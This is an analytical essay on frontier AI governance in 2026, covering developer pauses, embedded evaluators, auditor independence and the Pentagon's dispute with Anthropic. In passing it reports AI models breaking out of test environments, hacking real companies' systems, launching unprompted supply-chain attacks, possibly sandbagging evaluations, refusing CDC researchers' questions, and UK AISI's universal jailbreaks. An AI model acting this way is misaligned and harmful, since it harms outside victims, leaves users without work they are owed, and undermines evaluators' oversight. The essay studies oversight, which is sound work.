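Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause developing more powerful models if the company could not make them adequately safe. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

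Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap for its safeguards and regular reports on its models' risks.

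This argument is coherent, and Anthropic made the change openly instead of quietly breaking the old rule. A promise that a company would abandon in a crisis may be worse than none, because governments might rely on it. Outsiders can also examine the risk reports, and METR has reviewed several.

But competition was the reason for wanting a promise. A developer with a comfortable lead can pause with little risk of falling behind, and the public most needs protection when the race is close and developers are most tempted to cut corners. In version 3, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in that situation. The change also shows how little a self-imposed rule binds a company that can rewrite it, whereas amending a statute would have required legislators' votes.

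### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped valuable work that summer. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and by 25 July it had stopped all related training. On 18 August it said it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

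Anthropic, by contrast, said days before OpenAI's announcement that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

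OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the strongest evidence that company safeguards can outweigh commercial interests. A pause in training can end before customers notice, but giving up a release date lets rivals compete for them. OpenAI could have released the model with a warning and a promise to fix it later. The commercial loss depends on how long OpenAI withholds the model and whether another takes its place.

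### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

More than 100 people then signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what such a promise should involve. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose what access they had received, and have no other significant business with the company. They also wanted each developer to host evaluators from several organizations, who would be free to disagree publicly. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warned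 that embedding evaluators might not achieve much if their findings carried little weight in companies' decisions.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the team has six members, and Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic cannot block publication, though it can ask METR to remove information in categories defined in advance. These terms come close to what Amodei promised, but the arrangement is too new to show what happens when METR publishes something embarrassing.

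OpenAI took longer and seems to have delivered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes they are a first step towards employee-level access, and OpenAI calls them a first phase.

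Between the pledge and those agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators may learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them, no matter how much access the contract gives.

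### How voluntary were these decisions?

No regulator publicly ordered the pauses or the evaluators, but both companies were under pressure. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their models' break-ins had become news. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group behind SB 813, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Some of the work had to stop anyway because OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's own research systems, so stopping that work was not a sacrifice for the public's benefit.

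Before the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. It found the compromise on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. After the incident became public, OpenAI stopped work for weeks. This suggests that publicity mattered, but OpenAI also knew more by then. In early July, it did not know that its agents were about to attack another company.

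At least one earlier pause is harder to attribute to exposure, because outsiders did not know about the problem when OpenAI acted. Mowshowitz praises the company for suspending a model's internal use to build new safeguards, then describing the problem in detail to the public. Pausing an internal tool is, however, a smaller sacrifice than delaying a product.

Defenders of self-policing count on developers to protect their reputations, and a pause made for that reason still counts. But in 2026 companies also faced the prospect of new laws, so their pauses are poor evidence that they would behave the same way if governments promised never to regulate them.

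A pause after a public incident is only weak evidence that a developer is committed to pausing when there is danger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a committed developer pauses in 90% of dangerous situations, whether or not outsiders know about them, while a developer that cares only about its reputation pauses in 80% of the public ones and 10% of the secret ones. The committed developer is then only about 1.1 times as likely as the other to pause in a public situation (90 ÷ 80), but nine times as likely to pause in a secret one (90 ÷ 10).

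The most convincing evidence that a developer's promises hold under pressure would be a costly pause that started before any scandal and continued while a rival launched. The developer would have published the trigger and the conditions for resuming in advance, and outsiders would confirm that it had met those conditions. OpenAI's August pause nearly met the test of competition, because OpenAI held back its largest run while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models. But the pause followed a public disaster, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. If a company launched a model after its published trigger had been met, that would be strong evidence against that company. One long pause would not prove that every developer could be trusted.

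The safeguards need a separate test. METR or another outside evaluator could repeat July's evaluation with models at least as capable, to see whether the new isolation holds and whether staff stop work when the alarm sounds. Evaluators with access like METR's at Anthropic could also learn about pauses that the press never reports and about cases where the company continued after a warning. Their reports will help settle the question only if they cover those decisions as well as the models.

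## Whether an auditor paid by the developer can be independent

An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to leave the worst findings out of a report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where the most polluting factories must hire private auditors and send the results to the state's pollution regulator.

### The trial in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of a different system. The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes.

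1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. They tended to report readings just below the limit, sometimes without taking one. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

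Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. A shortage of honest auditors therefore does not fully explain the problem in Gujarat.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. It also took place under a regulator that received the reports and could close a plant. If the reports had gone only to the plants' owners, the auditors might have become more honest without the air getting any cleaner.

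The incentive to please a client is probably stronger in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. An auditor there who lost one plant had hundreds of other possible clients, and auditors still skewed their readings in clients' favor. An evaluator that offends one of the six companies that signed the White House accord may lose a sixth of its market.

Assigning auditors by lottery is harder for frontier AI. A lottery works best when auditors are interchangeable, and there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organizations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Even fewer can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

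Back-checks also need an agreed way to measure. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two honest evaluators may get different scores from the same model because one gave it better tools or more time. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a single model to groups of agents, and called it "a mess."

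Secure enclaves could help expose invented results. If a signed record shows exactly which model and test produced a score, a second team can rerun the test on that model and check the score. But an auditor who wants to please the developer can still choose an easy test and report the score accurately.

### Private checking in other industries

Other industries have relied on private checkers for decades, with mixed results.

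| Case | Who pays | Who picks the checker | Who sees the findings | Who stands behind the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | A regulator, without systematic back-checks |
| Gujarat, trial system | A central fund | A lottery | The plant and the regulator | A regulator, with random back-checks |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The seller of the bond | The seller | The public sees the grade | A regulator with new and limited powers |
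| Arthur Andersen at Enron | Enron | Enron | The public sees the auditor's opinion | Rival accounting firms, and a regulator that mostly acted afterwards |
| Boeing's delegated certification | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing and the aviation regulator | The aviation regulator |
| Nuclear peer inspection | All operators, through membership fees | The industry's institute | Operators, their insurer and the nuclear regulator | The nuclear regulator |
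| Underwriters Laboratories | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The public sees which products passed | Insurers, retailers and local inspectors |

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into bonds and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could take the deal to another. According to the federal commission that investigated the crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83% of that year's top-rated securities were later downgraded. The agencies also made honest mistakes about house prices, so the conflict of interest does not explain the whole failure. But publishing the grades clearly wasn't enough to prevent it, as few investors could check the work behind them.

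Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen therefore risked losing more than the audit fee if it challenged Enron's accounts. Accounting firms also reviewed one another at the time. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report, published weeks after Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

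Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The same law barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made directors who are independent of management responsible for hiring the auditor. Companies still pay for their audits. In 2023 the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected, which fell to 39% in 2024. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Its inspections find problems that a friendly review by a rival auditor can miss.

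The Boeing case suggests that a strong regulator is not enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground any aircraft, but it let Boeing employees act on its behalf in certifying the 737 MAX. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation. The FAA also did not fully understand the flight control software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. It could have demanded changes, but it depended on Boeing to identify what needed changing. Congress later required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

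The nuclear industry's inspectors have a better record, although they also work for the industry. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO gives the plant a grade. The heads of the other companies hear about it, and the industry's insurer can use it to set premiums. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s, though the government had also tightened its rules.

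INPO still needed that government regulator. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the owner to fix the problems. In 1987, after reports of operators asleep in the control room, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers have a reason to care about one another's safety, because a serious accident at any company could lead to regulation of all of them. But nuclear operators mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they could show one another their problems without losing customers. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic, much of what they learned would help OpenAI compete with it.

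Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the strongest evidence that a company can pay for an honest check of its own products. Manufacturers pay UL to test products such as lamps and heaters, and UL makes unannounced factory visits to confirm that they still build what it tested. A certificate that nobody respects is of little use to a manufacturer, because insurers lose money when certified products start fires and local inspectors can refuse equipment that lacks a recognized mark. Fires are also common enough to reveal a bad test within a few years, but the worst dangers from AI may not be.

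These cases are famous because they went very well or very badly, so they aren't a fair sample. Still, industry paid for the checks in all of them except the reformed system in Gujarat, so who pays doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. The checks worked better when someone who would suffer from a false pass could see the results and act on them, and worse when the company could replace the checker, or slow its employees' careers, and nobody repeated the work. An auditor paid by a frontier developer can probably be independent if the developer can't drop it for a bad report and a third party examines its work, but few AI evaluators have either protection.

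### What evaluators depend on

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reserves the term "third-party" for evaluators who have no contract with the company and calls those who do "second-party". Most outside evaluators who see a frontier model before its release are second-party by this definition, because they need the developer's agreement to get access. Researchers without a contract can say what they like, but they usually have to wait for the public version, and a developer may threaten to sue them for probing it.

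The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and to add expertise "where appropriate". These assessments complement risk assessments by the company's own staff. This is a reasonable way to get a second opinion, but the company decides when to get one.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on AI auditors, told CalMatters that evaluators feel they "have to be careful" if they want developers to invite them again. She did not name them, and nobody has shown how often this worry changes a report. In Gujarat the researchers could measure the chimneys' emissions themselves, but no one has yet done the equivalent for AI evaluations.

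The effect on evaluators' time is easier to document. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit and then got only four days, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

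Evaluators may also lack information. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have deliberately underperformed. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, cites this as a reason to give evaluators deeper access. METR published the warning, so a dependent evaluator can be candid about the limits of its work. But a reader who sees only that METR tested the model may not know about those limits.

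METR has gone further than most to avoid financial dependence. It takes no payment from AI companies, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to Formosa Deportiva. But it accepts free use of the companies' models. According to NPR, METR says that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also shares a research centre with some of the developers' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

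David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, The Straits Times). His objection has some force, but banning such ties would disqualify many of the people able to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before advising the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. METR addresses this through a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias.

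On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it could survive losing an evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit could. But it also works with Anthropic to sell Claude to businesses, and a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt those sales. Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a similar conflict because a dispute over Enron's accounts would have put its consulting fees at risk.

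The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators came out the same day. It says that an evaluator should have no other significant business with a frontier developer, and that no developer should own or govern an evaluator or pay it according to what it finds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, was among the first 100 or so signatories. CalMatters later counted more than 200 researchers and evaluators, including the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as signatories of what appears to be the same letter.

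These conditions would allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee. Accenture seems to fail the first, while METR appears to meet all three despite its social ties to the companies. The letter asks evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, which is probably the most anyone can demand in such a small field.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a testing company, was the contractor behind Anthropic's three break-ins. The same faulty set-up also connected models it was testing for OpenAI, Meta and Google to the real internet. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that in one OpenAI test, the imaginary target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

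*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

When a journalist asked Irregular on 7 August whether the problem had affected other clients, the company said its investigation was continuing and declined to give details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already told the developers concerned by then. The public did not learn about Google for another six weeks.

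There is no sign that Irregular softened a test result to please a client. It reported the problem to the companies that had hired it, as contractors normally do. But Irregular was at least partly responsible for the problem, so it had its own reasons to say little. A duty to report to a regulator would have left neither Irregular nor its clients a choice about disclosing the problem.

One faulty test environment caused the incidents, which had also looked at first like separate failures at each company. Constantin points out that this is evidence more about how the developers manage a supplier than about their models, whereas it would have been evidence about the models if four developers had each lost control of one. If each company had used a different contractor, the same mistake would probably have affected only one of them.

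### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Under **pooled funding**, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told CalMatters that companies and governments should set one up to keep AI evaluation from repeating the mistakes of bond ratings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this work still has no settled funding system and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". An article in Tech Policy Press also proposes a fund, arguing that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

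Paying auditors from a pool would take modest sums. A levy of 0.1% on one developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year, more than METR received in 2024. But if the fund were voluntary, it could shrink after a harsh report that annoyed contributors enough. A pool also wouldn't give auditors access, which METR still needs developers to grant even though it takes no money from them.

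Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. The experts who advised Governor Newsom asked California to consider assigning evaluations, though not necessarily at random. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Senate voted for a similar reform, a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new bonds. The final law ordered a study instead, and the regulator never adopted the idea.

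If AI auditors were assigned by lottery, there would be few to draw from. Suppose that four organizations can test a model for biological dangers. If one has business with the developer and another is busy, only two are left in the draw, and the developer will soon meet both again. The developer can no longer reward a mild report with another audit, but it can still offer the auditor's staff jobs. An assigned auditor also needs a legal right of access, because a developer that agreed to host METR might refuse an auditor it didn't choose.

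Publication rights stop a developer from suppressing an unfavorable report. The September letter asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, and METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to granting it. Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality, which investors couldn't do with credit ratings. Some details, such as a working method for making a weapon, have to stay secret, so someone has to decide what to remove. Publication rights also don't oblige a developer to invite the evaluator back.

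Using several auditors at once would make it harder for one timid or careless auditor to hide a problem. The letter asks for this, and Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with several evaluators in the long run, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organizations.

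Suppose each of three auditors has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 94% (1 − 0.4^3). If all three use the same test, they may all miss the same flaw, so the chance stays near 60%. The developer would also have to give three teams access to its secrets, and could quote the mildest report in its publicity.

**Liability for the auditor** would make it expensive to pass a model that should have failed. Investors can already sue accountants who approve false accounts, but liability has received less attention in the debate about AI. When a 2010 law exposed credit rating agencies to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the official documents for new bonds, the agencies refused to let sellers quote them. Sales of some bonds stalled, and within days the regulator suspended the requirement to include a rating. AI evaluators might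 likewise stop testing for the most dangerous abilities, where a mistake would cost the most. Most evaluators could not pay for a large disaster anyway. If METR collected all $71 million of its commitments, it could cover about 7% of a $1 billion loss.

A narrower form of liability would punish auditors only for lying or skipping work they claimed to have done. Suppose an audit firm can earn an extra $200,000 by hiding a bad result. If a back-check has a 20% chance of exposing the deception and the penalty is $5 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, five times the gain. That would deter fraud without making auditors liable for whatever harm AI causes, but someone would have to run the back-checks.

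Most of these remedies need a law, because otherwise a developer can turn away an auditor whose terms it dislikes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that the law should require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CalMatters that organizations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent audits that are only for show.

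Illinois will soon provide some evidence. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits are mandatory, but each developer commissions its own, so the auditor will still have a reason to please the client. A regulator could measure how much this incentive affects the audits by having a second auditor, chosen at random, repeat some of the work.

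## Whether government is able and fit to oversee frontier AI

Running back-checks, assigning auditors and guaranteeing their access all require a public body with some authority. People who doubt that government should have this job usually worry either that officials may lack the skill to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, or that they may use their power to punish companies they dislike. A bigger budget would help with the first problem but might make the second worse.

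### Staff, money and access

The American and British testing bodies differ greatly in size. In 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the institute that became CAISI. By 2025 UK AISI had about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. Even the British budget would cover less than two-thirds of a training run at the 10^26 threshold, at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Testing costs much less than training, so a public tester doesn't have to outspend developers, but it needs people who understand the models about as well as the developers' own staff do.

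Government pay makes those people hard to hire. US law caps most federal salaries at just under $200,000, and UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. A leading developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much. Still, UK AISI has hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people will take a pay cut to do this work. There may not be enough of them for every country that wants a testing body.

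The EU's AI Office can legally demand a model's weights, while CAISI and UK AISI need developers' agreement to test a model before release. Yet the Office had 40 safety staff before enforcement began, fewer than UK AISI. Split evenly across the six companies that signed the White House accord, that would be six or seven people per company, about as many as METR alone has inside Anthropic.

Washington has more technical capacity than CAISI's budget suggests, because other agencies have technical staff too. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026 on early access to new models, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to be covered. The NSA's staff attack and defend computer systems professionally. But the assessments cover only hacking ability, so a model that could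 help someone design a pathogen might go unnoticed. They are also classified, so it is hard for outside researchers to judge their quality.

### What UK AISI has shown

UK AISI provides the best evidence that a public body can do this work. In December 2025 it reported finding a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests, for every system it had tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the older of two models released six months apart, and more than seven hours for the newer one. A regulator could use such a result, because it shows both that a safeguard has improved and that a determined expert can still break it.

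In September 2026, UK AISI published its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra carried out an unprompted supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they depend on) against targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

Astra was therefore 4.6 times as likely as its predecessor to do this under the same conditions. The test doesn't measure how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use, because the targets were simulated and customers get the version with filters, but it shows that government testers can find a dangerous tendency in a frontier model and tell the public about it. UK AISI could not have made OpenAI delay the release, however bad the result.

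Some of UK AISI's test runs in July also led to unsanctioned actions on the live internet, the same kind of failure that OpenAI, Anthropic and their contractor had that year. Government testers remove safeguards for the same reason developers do, so a leak from their tests can be just as dangerous. Any law that makes developers report such incidents should probably cover government testers too.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

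Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts of the best-documented case of possible misuse, which began with a Pentagon contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

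That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on how the military could use Claude and to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a person controlling the attack. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

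Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company working with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote the four-page justification for the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that an installed model doesn't change by itself. The government did not rebut this evidence, but then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Yet the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

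The memo gives reason to doubt officials' skill as well as their motives. Either they misunderstood how the model worked, or the technical details did not matter because Hegseth had already announced the result. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence before any designation. The officials who recommended this designation relied on a risk analysis from the chief information officer and attached Michael's memo. A technical body with a duty to review the claims might have caught the error in time.

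### Two courts and one set of facts

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the first of the two laws, Section 3252, which Congress wrote to deal with an "adversary" that might sabotage military systems. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

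The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures as harmless.

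The majority also cited two incidents, described in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had allegedly objected to a possible military operation. Lin had read the same incidents differently. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. The alleged objection was a comment by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

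The majority's concern about refusals is still reasonable, because an army can't rely on a model that might stop helping during an operation, whatever its maker intended. That is a good reason to buy another model, but a weaker one to stop contractors from using Claude in their own work for the Pentagon, and it can't explain Hegseth's attempt to ban them from doing any business with Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly and feared "new red lines".

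The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The appeals court did not say that Lin had misread Section 3252. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent and would have ruled for Anthropic, Steptoe reports. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that it was because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found "no causal connection" with the criticism and blamed the failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two causes were hard to separate because, as both courts knew, the talks had failed over the limits Anthropic was defending in public.

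Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the first designation, and the second remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

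If the ruling stands, it could affect companies that have nothing to do with AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send unprotected staff into a war zone, or whether a cloud provider would become one if it threatened to cut off a government customer that hadn't paid.

### Who should set limits on military use

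Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the armed forces' future, "not unelected tech executives". Supporters of public agencies make the same argument from consent, but here the government is making it as a customer. Anthropic could tighten its terms next year or sell itself to a buyer with different principles, and voters would have no say in either decision.

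Michael made the most practical version of this argument in a court declaration, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, his alarm is understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception.

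Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can legally buy a great deal of personal data, but until recently they lacked the staff to combine it into a profile of every citizen. A contract that permits every lawful use would allow uses that legislators had not foreseen.

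A supplier that declines to sell for one purpose has much less power than one that can stop an operation. When Pfizer barred the use of its drugs in executions in 2016, American states kept the death penalty and looked for other drugs or methods. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors without such concerns, which suggests that its refusal would have delayed the military only briefly, if at all. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce the two limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

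The argument for government control is stronger if only one or two companies can supply the necessary model, or if every supplier imposes the same limits, because a few executives would then be making national policy. Its strength also depends on what the limits are. In November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is a much longer list than the two uses in the court record.

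Congress would be a better place to set such limits than a contract or a cabinet secretary's post. It could forbid the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared, or permit it after a public debate, and the rule would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Until Congress decides, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision mostly to the officials who want to use the model. A company's right to refuse is then a modest check, but only while the government can't punish it for refusing.

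### Executive Order 14409

The executive order of 2 June asked developers to cooperate and did not threaten them. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access. Developers can ask whether a new model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps them choose.

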